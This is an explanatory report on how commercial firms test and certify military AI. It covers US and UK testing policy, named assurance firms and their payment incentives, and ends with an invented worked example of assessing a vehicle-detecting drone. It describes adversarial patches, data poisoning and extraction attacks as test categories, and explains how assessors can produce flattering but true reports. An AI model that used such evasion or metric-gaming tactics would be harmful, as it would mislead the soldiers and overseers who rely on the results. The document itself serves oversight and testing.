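# Commercial AI assurance firms in defence procurement and their incentives to certify

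## Testing, assurance and certification in military purchasing

Armed forces increasingly buy artificial intelligence (AI) from commercial companies, and other companies sell them tests of whether that AI works reliably, including when an opponent tries to fool it. The industry calls this assurance, which means gathering and judging evidence that a system will work as intended in stated conditions. The vendor is the company selling the AI, and the assessor is the person or firm that tests the system and reports on it. A third-party assessor is neither the vendor nor the buyer. The programme office is the part of a defence ministry responsible for buying and delivering a particular system, and its staff usually want that system to arrive on time.

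### How a system gets approved

Suppose an army wants a drone that picks out enemy vehicles with a camera and a trained model. The vendor tests it first, using its own staff and whatever images it has. Engineers then carry out developmental testing, which compares the drone with the specification. If the contract demands that it spot a truck at two kilometres in daylight, they park a truck two kilometres away and count how often the drone detects it.

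The U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. Chapter 4* defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable. For example, ordinary soldiers fly a drone in bad weather while others jam the radio link and hide trucks under netting. A drone can pass every developmental test and still fail this one, because a specification is only a guess, often years old, about what combat will require.

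Certification is a formal statement that a system or firm meets a specified requirement. Others may rely on it instead of repeating the assessment themselves. But a certificate may be based on a month of field trials or on documents that the vendor filled in, and someone who sees only the certificate can't tell which.

In judging any of these assessments, it helps to know who pays for it, who chooses the assessor, and who relies on the result. When a vendor runs its own tests, it pays for them and picks the testers, and the buyer relies on the result if there is no better evidence.

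Each major American weapons programme pays for operational testing from its own funds, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a plain-language summary of the law. The testing is therefore buyer-paid, meaning that the ministry covers the cost rather than the company under assessment. People who worked on the system for a contractor may not run its operational tests. A study based only on simulations or document review does not count as an operational test. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10, § 4171*, a contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for evaluating it. A major programme needs this testing before it can move past its first small production batches, so the people relying on the result include the defence secretary, Congress and eventually the soldiers who receive the weapon.

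Buyer-paid does not mean disinterested, though. The programme is still funding an exam that it badly wants to pass.

### Why learned behaviour is harder to approve

With ordinary software, engineers write down what the system must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, and trace each of those to code they can inspect and test. They can't fully do this with machine learning, because an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples, and nobody writes the rule for what a truck looks like. In its 2024 directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the British Ministry of Defence concedes that engineers often lose traceability at the most detailed level of requirements. It also accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even within a system's operational design domain, meaning the environments, inputs,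 users and opponents for which the ministry has approved it. Without a rule to inspect, the case for approval has to rely on test results, and it is hard to establish how much those can prove.

Retraining a drone's model on desert images may make it less accurate on forest images, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, so the ministry tells its teams to test old behaviour as well as new after every update. An unchanged model can also become less accurate when the enemy repaints its trucks or the army fits a different camera. JSP 936 therefore also calls for monitoring in service, and for new evidence when the underlying hardware changes substantially. Civilian products bring a further gap, which the ministry calls the "military delta", because a system built for peaceful roads has probably never been used around people who want it to fail.

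A lorry stays more or less the same for twenty years after approval, but a learned system can change each time it is retrained. Its approval describes the system only as it was when tested, so somebody has to pay for a new assessment after each retraining.

### The American test office and the 2025 cuts

Much of the argument over independent testing concerns the US Defense Department's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recounts that Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests embarrassingly. Three years later, Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties because the Army had run unrealistic survivability tests on its Bradley fighting vehicle. Congress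 wanted an independent opinion because the services were testing weapons they themselves wanted to buy.

The Army, Navy and Air Force run the tests and write the first evaluations. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reviews their test plans and writes its own assessment. Its role in developmental testing is only advisory, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, but the services must give it their records and data and must admit its observers on request. It reports every year to Congress and the defence secretary.

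On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a reduction from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. That is a cut of about half, but critics put it at 74%. Part of the difference seems to come from the starting point. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, later counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled.

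In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these functions slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The memo does not break down that sum or list the redundant functions.

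In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official makes a better argument for the cuts than the memo does. The official said the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe because the services have their own robust testing system. The official would worry more about a change in testing standards, which the order did not appear to involve.

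Critics answer that DOT&E existed to provide a second opinion. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues, in part, that buying faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save. Unnamed sources told Albon (2025), for *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, that DOT&E's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, had at least partly triggered the order. The memo neither supports nor contradicts this claim, which should carry limited weight because the sources are anonymous.

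The most careful evidence on the effects is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, which concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The officers thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It is fair to discount their accounts somewhat because they were describing the loss of their own colleagues, but they are also best placed to judge the effects.

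GAO's figures also point to reduced scrutiny. The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had ended or merged with others, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. Still, POGO noticed that the Army's new rifle, its first wholly new standard-issue design since the M16 family, was among those that lost DOT&E's oversight of operational testing. DOT&E has since regained some of its staff posts. The rows of GAO's staffing table add up to 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

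DOT&E's coverage is thinnest in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that lets programmes skip many of the traditional steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list held only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to monitor more of them. Action officers told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing altogether.

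The office's latest plans bear on the former official's real worry, a change in standards. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March 2026, the office said it intends to overhaul testing policy, draw on data from contractors' own tests, and "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. There are good reasons to do this. Testers who arrive early find faults while they are cheap to fix. The report also includes a lengthy defence of statistical rigour. But the separation keeps the vendor's evidence apart from the evidence meant to check it, and a smaller office will find it harder to tell whether contractors' data can be trusted.

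The answer to the third question, who relies on the result, has also changed. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, as POGO documented. Readers now need an access card issued by the department. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible, but it is a weaker reason for withdrawing old reports that were already unclassified and that POGO has since archived for anyone to read. In an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argued that the law requires a public version. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the department or the vendor to tell them whether a weapon passed.

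### Britain's AI directive

DOT&E covers weapons in general, while Britain has written rules specifically for AI. The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The Defence AI Centre helps manage the directive, gives technical guidance and coordinates training, but systems are not all required to pass an examination there. Examining them remains the job of project teams and the senior officers above them. Each major budget-holding organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that suitable assurance is in place.

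Every use of AI gets one of five risk ratings: minor, moderate, major, severe or critical. The ministry calls this ethical risk, but its ethical principles include reliability, robustness and security, so the rating covers much of what an engineer would call risk. Minor and moderate cases stay within the budget-holding organisation. Major cases go to a ministry-level committee, such as the one that approves investments. Severe and critical cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

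The approval level depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. Evidence that a control works can therefore lower a system's risk rating, so that the team doesn't need approval from someone more senior. This gives a team in a hurry a reason to want a favourable assessment, even when the ministry is paying for it.

JSP 936 is less definite about who the assessor should be. It calls for a separate verification team, with its own data, to check a model's performance, but does not specify who employs that team. AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence as AI built in-house, and the ministry warns that its teams may have to set up extra assurance capacity where a supplier's evidence is inadequate. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools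 were still in development.

Some of those tools have since been published. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon treats as a guide to the evidence that suppliers should expect to produce. The second part of JSP 936, with the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is unavailable to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a tool developed with the government's defence laboratory. A supplier or assessor without a contact inside the ministry would have to work from the first part.

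### Does less state testing mean more commercial testing?

Reduced state testing seems likely to create more opportunities for commercial assessors, though this is an inference rather than an established finding. The systems still need checking, the state has fewer specialists to do it, and firms sell the service. British policy is consistent with this inference, since JSP 936 requires teams to bring in outside organisations when in-house competence is insufficient. However, the stated aim is for these organisations to supervise the ministry's staff and build up their skills, so the need for outside help is meant to fall over time.

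The American evidence that a market is opening for commercial assurance firms is less clear. Hegseth's order gave officials seven days to end all contractor support to DOT&E, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days, subject to the deputy secretary's review. The contractor that held DOT&E's test data was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works for the government, so restoring that support would do little for commercial firms. DOT&E's plan to use more contractor data could even exclude third-party assessors, if programme offices decide that the vendor's own results are enough.

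The evidence does not include a direct case of a programme office hiring a commercial assessor because DOT&E had reduced its oversight. It is also possible that nobody replaces DOT&E, and that a programme dropped from the oversight list goes ahead with one fewer opinion.

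## The firms, their contracts and who pays them

Commercial firms test AI for armed forces, and some of their contracts are public, but the size of this trade is hard to establish. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that at least 524 companies worked in AI assurance in Britain in 2024 and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. These figures cover the civilian market, with no separate figure for defence, and third-party firms are only a small part of that market. The roadmap also cites an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms but doesn't explain how the two counts relate.

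The government thinks the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. That would be an eighteenfold increase in eleven years, and the forecast comes from a department that wants the industry to grow. The same department calls the quality of the services on sale unclear and notes that no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issues any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems. A company could hold such a certificate and still build a drone that misses trucks, because the certificate only covers how the company organises its AI work.

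The government promised a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assessor needs, and launched it in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). A professional register, if one is created, will come later. For now, a ministry has to judge an assessor by its record, owners and other customers.

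### Advai, a specialist tester

Advai, a London company founded in March 2020, looks for ways to make AI systems fail. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study by the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), gives the company's motto as "We don't make AI - we break it". DASA funds inventions for the British military and has paid for Advai's research since 2020, beginning with ways to fool image-recognition and language models without a human noticing. Advai then worked with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on printed patterns that confuse cameras. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, said a drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss it entirely.

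The motto slightly oversimplifies Advai's work. DASA also credits the company with a system that automatically retrains AI models in the field, so it sells ways to fix models as well as ways to find their faults. Advai also has customers outside defence. It advertises its part in a programme run by Britain's financial regulator for testing AI in financial services, and DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) mentions earlier work with the government's AI Safety Institute.

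Advai is a small firm. Endole's *Advai Ltd*, a summary of its company filings, shows 21 employees in the year to March 2025, about £144,000 in the bank and net assets of about £746,000. Its accounts don't report turnover, so outsiders can't work out what share of its income comes from the Ministry of Defence. But with so little cash, it would notice the loss of one government contract.

Advai's best-known defence job is the AI Model Arena, a platform on which the UK Ministry of Defence compares competing suppliers' AI models by running the same tests on them. It grew out of work for the Royal Navy. The ministry ran its first independent side-by-side tests of several suppliers' models with Advai and a Home Office unit called the Accelerated Capability Environment. In November 2025 the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a version for the Defence AI Centre, open to up to 100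 suppliers, who would go through successive rounds of selection. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*.

The ministry describes the Arena as a platform for sorting suppliers early, ahead of the more comprehensive testing it expects before deployment. A good result leads a procurement team to look more closely at a model, but does not certify it. The result still matters a lot to suppliers, because those that do badly may never reach the later tests.

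The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* invited suppliers to compete to provide object-detection models for a swarm of autonomous land-warfare drones. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, a body inside the ministry that wants the capability, sponsored the competition. Stage 1 ran on the Arena from 16 September 2026 and was due to end on 11 October. Suppliers who got through would then spend about two weeks developing their models with military users, and a third stage would follow in early 2027. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the tender on a commercial database, gives its value as £2.5 million. This appears to be money for the winning suppliers rather than Advai's fee for running the tests.

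### Who pays for the Arena, and who owns Advai?

Suppliers probably don't pay to enter the Arena. The UK Ministry of Defence told them to register on it and on one of the ministry's purchasing lists, and mentioned no fee. Advai's own description also suggests that entry is free. *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025) says the company designs the tests with a customer that has a military problem to solve, and vendors then submit their trained models. It also claims, without giving data, that an organisation can evaluate up to 20 times more models in half the time, for less than the price of a traditional pilot project. Advai would have little reason to advertise these savings to buyers if it charged vendors for entry.

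None of this is a published payment term. The ministry's announcement doesn't give the value of Advai's contract or identify the budget that funds it. Some of the money might come from the project's third partner, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), through which the government backs young companies whose technology has military or intelligence uses.

NSSIF's involvement may mean that the state owns part of the company testing its suppliers. NSSIF's *Pathways* says the fund takes minority stakes on commercial terms, and NSSIF's *Our priorities* lists AI security and assurance among the fields it wants to invest in. But according to NSSIF's *What we do*, the fund also pays companies under contract to develop products with government users. The Arena fits that description well, and such a contract would make NSSIF a partner without giving it any shares.

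There is no evidence that NSSIF owns part of Advai, but company filings don't rule out a small holding. Endole lists four shareholders. Two of them, Sully and a fellow director, Christopher Jefferson, appear as the people with significant control, and CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd* still showed two individuals with more than 25% each in May 2026. Neither summary names the other two shareholders. Advai issued new shares in February and July 2025, a few months before the ministry announced the Arena. The fund's own name might not appear on a shareholder list, since British Business Bank's *Co-investing in advanced technologies* explains that NSSIF invests directly through British Technology Investments Ltd and indirectly through other vehicles. The ministry could confirm whether NSSIF holds any shares.

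### Deloitte and the consultancies

The Defence AI Centre also buys assurance from Deloitte, a consultancy. On 16 December 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence awarded £17.5 million of contracts, before VAT, for technical support to the centre. The ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) divides the work into five lots, which went to Deloitte (AI assurance), Advai (data science), Capgemini (data and technology), Applied Data Science Partners (generative AI) and Rowden Technologies ("Battlespace Advantage"). The notice gives only the total, so the value of Deloitte's share is unknown.

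The ministry calls this "client-side" support, meaning that the winners work for the buyer. The buyer therefore pays for Deloitte's assurance work, through a central body rather than the programme office for a particular weapon. Advai, the specialist tester, won the data science lot while Deloitte, a consultancy, won assurance, which is slightly surprising. The notice doesn't list the bidders for each lot, so Advai may never have competed for the assurance work.

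The award notice lists price as the only criterion, but the form is not reliable enough to show that the ministry chose on price alone. That would be alarming, because these firms will help it judge the safety of military AI. The field for the earlier notice in the same procurement contains "2010/S 123-123456", which looks like sample text left in by mistake. The form also lists the contractor as not being a small or medium-sized enterprise, although one of the five winners, Advai, has 21 employees. It describes the deal both as a framework agreement and as a set of single-supplier contracts.

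The process looks more ordinary than the notice suggests. The ministry received 49 tenders, and bidders had to pass a pre-qualification questionnaire, which buyers normally use to screen out firms that can't do the work, before it invited full offers. Price may then have decided between the qualified bidders, or the ministry may also have scored quality and filled in the notice badly. The bid pack, which suppliers received through the Defence Sourcing Portal, should contain the actual weighting.

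Advai built the platform on which the Defence AI Centre compares suppliers, and it now also sells data science to the centre. If its data scientists helped prepare a model that later entered the Arena, Advai would be testing its own work. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the notice gives too little detail about the data science lot to tell whether it could.

The centre hosts the Arena and pays an assurance consultant, and in July 2026 it was also preparing Programme Frontier, a large plan to buy advanced AI. In its *UK3* notice, the UK Ministry of Defence values the programme at about £100 million, with first contracts worth about £8 million. Frontier begins with tools to protect the ministry's networks, and the ministry wants products that staff can use within months. It specifically did not want "offers to provide evaluation of alternatives" in the first round, so outside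 assessors have nothing to bid for in this round. The products may still be tested, because bidders must show a measurable reduction in cyber risk.

American consultancies also sell assurance, and one of them owns part of an AI company. Noblis, a nonprofit research firm that works for government agencies, offers an AI safety service called Artificial Intelligence Assurance Implementation. Washington Technology's *Noblis' venture arm backs generative AI company* (2025) reported that Noblis's investment arm had bought a stake, on undisclosed terms, in Prediction Guard, which helps agencies run generative AI under security restrictions. Noblis's chief executive presented the investment as a chance to combine the two businesses, with the assurance service supporting the deployment of AI. If an agency hired Noblis to assess Prediction Guard's product, Noblis would have a financial interest in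 the company whose product it was assessing, though no such assignment is on record.

### Scale AI, a supplier that also tests

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, built its business on labelling images and text so that models can learn from them. In 2024 it won a one-year contract to design tests of large language models for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for spreading the use of AI across the Department of Defense. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating*, people from the department would help Scale write military questions with approved answers, which would be withheld from the models until testing. The CDAO would receive a framework for judging models and short documents describing what each model is good for. DefenseScoop did not give the contract's value.

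This was a central contract for tests that many programmes might use, so no programme office was paying for an assessment of its own system. But Scale already had close ties to the industry it was helping to examine. DefenseScoop lists Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make or sell language models, among Scale's partners. Scale was also working with the US Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military.

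About a year later Scale was supplying AI to the same department. In March 2025 it announced a prime contract from the Defense Innovation Unit for Thunderforge, a system that uses AI agents to help commanders plan operations. These agents are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as running a wargame and then revising the plan. Scale leads the project and contributes its own agents, while Anduril provides software and Microsoft provides language models. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale would not tell The Washington Times (2025) the price, and the unit did not answer when asked.

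The CDAO signed a much larger agreement with Scale in September 2025, with a ceiling of $100 million, and raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), written by Scale's own head of defence, gives the fullest description. The deal is an other transaction agreement, a type of US defence contract exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules. Any part of the department can send money to the central contracting office and order any Scale product or service without holding a new competition. The CDAO also pays part of the cost, which makes Scale cheaper for the unit placing the order.

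The new $500m figure is better read as a limit, though The Next Web's *Scale AI wins $500m Pentagon contract* (2026) treats it as money Scale has won. Harris calls it the "total potential value", and the department will reach it only if its units place enough orders. They do seem keen. Harris reports orders from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, and says that demand had exceeded the original ceiling within about eight months. These are the company's claims about its own sales, but the CDAO did agree to the increase.

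The agreement covers much more than testing. Units can buy a platform for building computer-vision models, a decision-making tool called Donovan that draws on large stores of intelligence and other data, and short engineering projects. Testing is one function of Scale's generative AI platform, which lets government staff adjust, test, evaluate and deploy language models on classified networks. Harris doesn't break down the orders by product, so the $500 million can't be used as an estimate of what the Pentagon spends on assurance. The Next Web describes Scale's role as data labelling and decision support, so the share spent on testing is probably small.

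Scale has thus both designed tests for the CDAO and sold AI through it within about two years. The announcements contain no sign that the office used the 2024 tests to judge Scale's own products, or that it ruled this out. A company that helped design a test has an advantage in passing it, even if it never looks at the answers.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's own AI work. (The Next Web dates the investment to June 2024 and still describes Wang as Scale's chief executive, both apparently mistakes.) Meta's shares carry no votes, which limits its formal control over Scale, but it would still profit from Scale's success. Meta also develops language models that compete with those of OpenAI and Google, and a rival whose model did badly in a Scale test might reasonably ask about the connection.

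### Security companies and their investors

In February 2022, two years before the Pentagon hired Scale, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, set up a blanket purchase agreement for AI testing. The agreement fixed terms in advance so that offices could order quickly, with a ceiling of $249 million shared among dozens of vendors. As with Scale's deal, the ceiling doesn't show how much anyone spent.

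Some firms that began by testing AI now belong to larger security and networking companies. Cisco, which makes network equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. F5, which sells software for running and protecting web applications, bought CalypsoAI in 2025. Both buyers wanted technology to protect AI systems from attack, a natural extension of testing how to attack them. This changes the business, because a security company may be able to sell the customer a product that fixes the problems found in testing, while a specialist tester earns its fee whatever it finds.

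Investors are paying for the growth of smaller firms. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026), a venture fund backed by NATO countries, has invested in RevEng.AI, which helps organisations work out what is inside software they did not write, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. This is software security more than AI assurance, but a ministry buying closed products has much the same problem. Safe Intelligence, a spinout from Imperial College London, is closer to Advai. It raised £4.15 million for software that checks how models behave across a wider range of conditions than ordinary tests cover (Silverman, *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*). Like Advai, it can also improve the models it examines. It has no documented defence contract.

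The field also receives civilian money. DNV, best known for inspecting and certifying ships, has committed $2.5 million to a San Francisco fund that invests only in AI assurance start-ups. This gives DNV a financial interest in many young assessors, some of which may later want defence work.

### The routes by which assessors get paid

The distinction between vendor-paid and buyer-paid work needs refining for defence, because people within a ministry have different interests. A programme office wants its own system to pass. A central office may have less at stake in any one system, although the Defence AI Centre and the CDAO both promote AI adoption and buy AI. Unlike a fee, investment funds the assessor's business rather than a particular assessment. A firm can have investors and still charge either the vendor or the buyer.

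Most of the documented defence money for commercial assessors comes from central budgets. The 2024 Scale contract and Deloitte's assurance lot are clear examples, and the Arena is very likely another. Programme offices also pay for testing, as American law requires of major weapons programmes, but the armed services do most of that testing. Scale's agreement allows individual units to buy testing tools with their own funds and a top-up from the CDAO. Harris does not identify an order for testing alone.

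The vendor-paid route is the most similar to credit ratings and the least documented in defence. It is common enough in the civilian market that the UK government worries about companies withholding information from the auditors they hire. British defence policy requires a supplier to produce evidence that its AI works, and nothing in the published directive stops the supplier from paying an outside firm to help. But none of the contracts described here involved a vendor paying a third-party assessor whose report a defence ministry then relied on.

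In its roadmap, the UK government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. Its *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* includes a challenge, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, on testing the security of AI agents. The state would become an early customer under that challenge. Both schemes cover the wider economy, so they could strengthen firms that sell to the military without creating military contracts.

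| Route | Who pays | Examples | Status in defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-paid | The company whose AI is under assessment | Civilian companies hiring outside auditors | Possible under British policy, but not documented for third-party assessors |
| Programme-paid | The office or military unit that wants the system | Operational testing of major US weapons; units ordering Scale's testing tools | Documented for testing by the armed services; available for commercial testing, with no testing-only order identified |
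| Centrally paid | A ministry-wide office | Scale's 2024 test design; Deloitte's assurance lot; probably the Arena | Documented |
| Centrally paid, new schemes | Government funds for the wider economy | The £11 million assurance fund; the challenge on AI agent security | Announced, with no defence contract documented |
| Investor-backed | Shareholders in the assessor, alongside its fees | NATO Innovation Fund in RevEng.AI; venture investors in Safe Intelligence | Documented for software security; an NSSIF stake in Advai is unconfirmed |

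## How a robustness assessment reaches a verdict

Whoever the client is, an assessor is paid to reach a verdict, and doing so takes many choices. An assessor testing the robustness of a drone that identifies enemy vehicles by camera, for example, wants to know how well its performance holds up when inputs are degraded, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated. At every step, the assessor can choose the less demanding option and still write a report in which every sentence is true.

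Two official documents set out what such an assessment should contain: Britain's JSP 936 and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Neither includes a worked example, so the drone's test results here are invented.

### Defining the operating conditions

The assessor starts by writing down the conditions in which the drone is supposed to work, for example in daylight, at heights of 100 to 400 metres, over farmland and villages. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires a clear definition of this operating context, and the approved version covers only the environment in which the AI has been shown to perform acceptably. The American manual requires testers to define the operational space and explain how the system performs across all of it.

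If the drone can't find trucks in snow, an easy solution is to exclude snow from the approved conditions and report a pass. This may be the right decision, because JSP 936 requires measures to bound a system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function, and a drone that works only in summer is still useful in summer. But the soldiers have to be told about the restriction, and they may receive the drone in January with a certificate but without the page that states it. The ministry also requires a demonstration of safe behaviour outside the approved conditions, so the assessor still has to test how the drone behaves in snow. Safe behaviour here might be a warning to the operator that the terrain is unfamiliar.

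### Choosing and labelling the images

Next the assessor needs images, and people to draw a box around every vehicle in them. JSP 936 keeps the verification team's data separate from the training data, which shapes the model, and the test data, which the developers use to check their progress. The American manual is stricter about secrecy. It requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see, that shares no instances with their data, and that contains both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The programme manager and the testing organisations jointly set up a "trusted agent" to help maintain this dataset, so the office that wants the system has some say in who the agent is.

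Drone video makes it easy to comply formally with the rule against common instances in the training and test sets. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different images, but testing a model on one after training it on the other is almost the same as testing it on its training data. An assessor who accepts test images from the same flights as the training images can still truthfully report that no image appears in both sets. The Ministry of Defence recommends collecting verification data separately "where possible", but it also lets teams split a single dataset if the parts keep the same characteristics as the whole.

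Labelling also leaves room for leniency. When two labellers disagree about whether a dark shape under the trees is a truck, the assessor can drop the image as ambiguous. This is sometimes sensible, since a wrong label makes a correct detection look like an error, but it can also remove hidden trucks from the test, and those are the ones the army most needs to find.

### Measuring ordinary performance

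Suppose the ordinary images, taken in clear daylight, contain 1,000 vehicles. The drone reports 1,200 detections, of which 900 are real vehicles (true positives, or TP) and 300 are false alarms (false positives, or FP). It misses the other 100 vehicles (false negatives, or FN).

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 1,200 = 75%

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

Precision is the share of the drone's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the vehicles that it finds. The US Department of Defense requires test strategies to include measures such as these, and also lists accuracy, the percentage of all predictions that are correct. Accuracy is misleading for this job. If the assessor cuts the images into 100,000 squares, of which 1,000 contain a vehicle, a broken drone that never reports anything is 99% accurate.

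The assessor must decide how closely the drone's box has to match the labeller's to count as a hit. The match is measured by dividing the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover together, and assessors often require a result of at least one half. Lowering the threshold to a third turns some misses into hits, although a box that far off may be useless for aiming.

The drone also gives each detection a confidence score, and the operator can hide detections below a chosen score. Raising that minimum removes false alarms and real vehicles together:

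| Minimum confidence | Detections | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 900 | 75% | 90% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 828 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| High | 700 | 672 | 96% | 67.2% |

A report could truthfully claim "precision of up to 96% and recall of up to 90%", although no single setting delivers both.

### Degrading the inputs

The assessor now makes the images worse. Software can add blur or sensor noise cheaply, and at several strengths. Snow-covered ground is harder to fake and probably needs new flights. With the minimum confidence set low, the invented drone does as follows:

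| Condition | Vehicles | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Motion blur | 150 | 129 | 86% |
| Sensor noise | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| Rain and fog | 150 | 117 | 78% |
| Snow-covered ground | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| All vehicles | 1,500 | 1,290 | 86% |

The verdict depends heavily on how strong the degradation is, because a results table can list both slight and severe blur as "motion blur". It also depends on where the blur came from. If the vendor trained the model on images blurred by the same software used in the test, its score will be a poor guide to how the drone performs when wind shakes the camera. The Ministry of Defence recommends care in validating synthetic data because a model can respond to features that a person wouldn't use. Artificial fog that looks convincing to the assessor may affect the model very differently from real fog.

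### Attacking the model

An enemy will try to fool the drone. To test for this, the assessor might print a confusing pattern, fix it to the roofs of 100 trucks and count how many trucks the drone still finds.

Accuracy under attack = vehicles still found / vehicles attacked

A stricter version counts a truck as found only if the drone finds it under every alteration the test allows, such as any pattern up to a metre square. Nobody can try every alteration, so the measured figure is an upper limit on this stricter score, and a cleverer attacker might push it lower. In the invented test, the drone finds 79 of the 100 trucks when they carry a pattern designed years ago to fool a different model, and 41 when the pattern is tuned to its own model. An assessor could report either number as accuracy under attack, but the 79 takes much less work to obtain.

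The American manual requires live-fire testing to include evasion, which is what the printed pattern does. The testing must also cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model, and attempts to extract information from the system. Tuning a pattern is easiest with access to the model's internal numbers, and the US Department of Defense tells testers to work with the programme manager on contract terms that provide this access. A vendor that treats those numbers as its main trade secret will probably resist such terms.

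In Britain, teams must tell the person who owns the risk about all remaining known vulnerabilities. An assessor who runs only the old pattern knows of fewer vulnerabilities, which leaves fewer to report. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the ministry's own science laboratory, Dstl, says that testers who find no negative evidence "probably haven't looked hard enough".

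### Checking the confidence scores

An operator with seconds to decide will rely on the drone's confidence score, so the score has to match how often the drone is right. Among detections with 90% confidence, about 90% should be real vehicles. To check this, the assessor groups the detections by score and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct.

Expected calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

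N is the total number of detections and nᵢ the number in group i, while aᵢ is the share of that group that were correct and cᵢ is its average confidence. The 1,200 daylight detections divide like this:

| Group | Detections | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 700 | 90% | 96% |
| Medium confidence | 300 | 60% | 52% |
| Low confidence | 200 | 45% | 36% |

The drone's confidence scores are too low for its best detections and too high for its weaker ones. Its calibration error is 7 percentage points. But if the assessor puts all 1,200 detections in one group, the average confidence and the share correct are both 75%, so the error falls to zero. Nobody would use a single group in practice, but choosing between five groups and fifteen can also change the result. The calibration error also leaves out trucks the drone missed, because they have no confidence scores.

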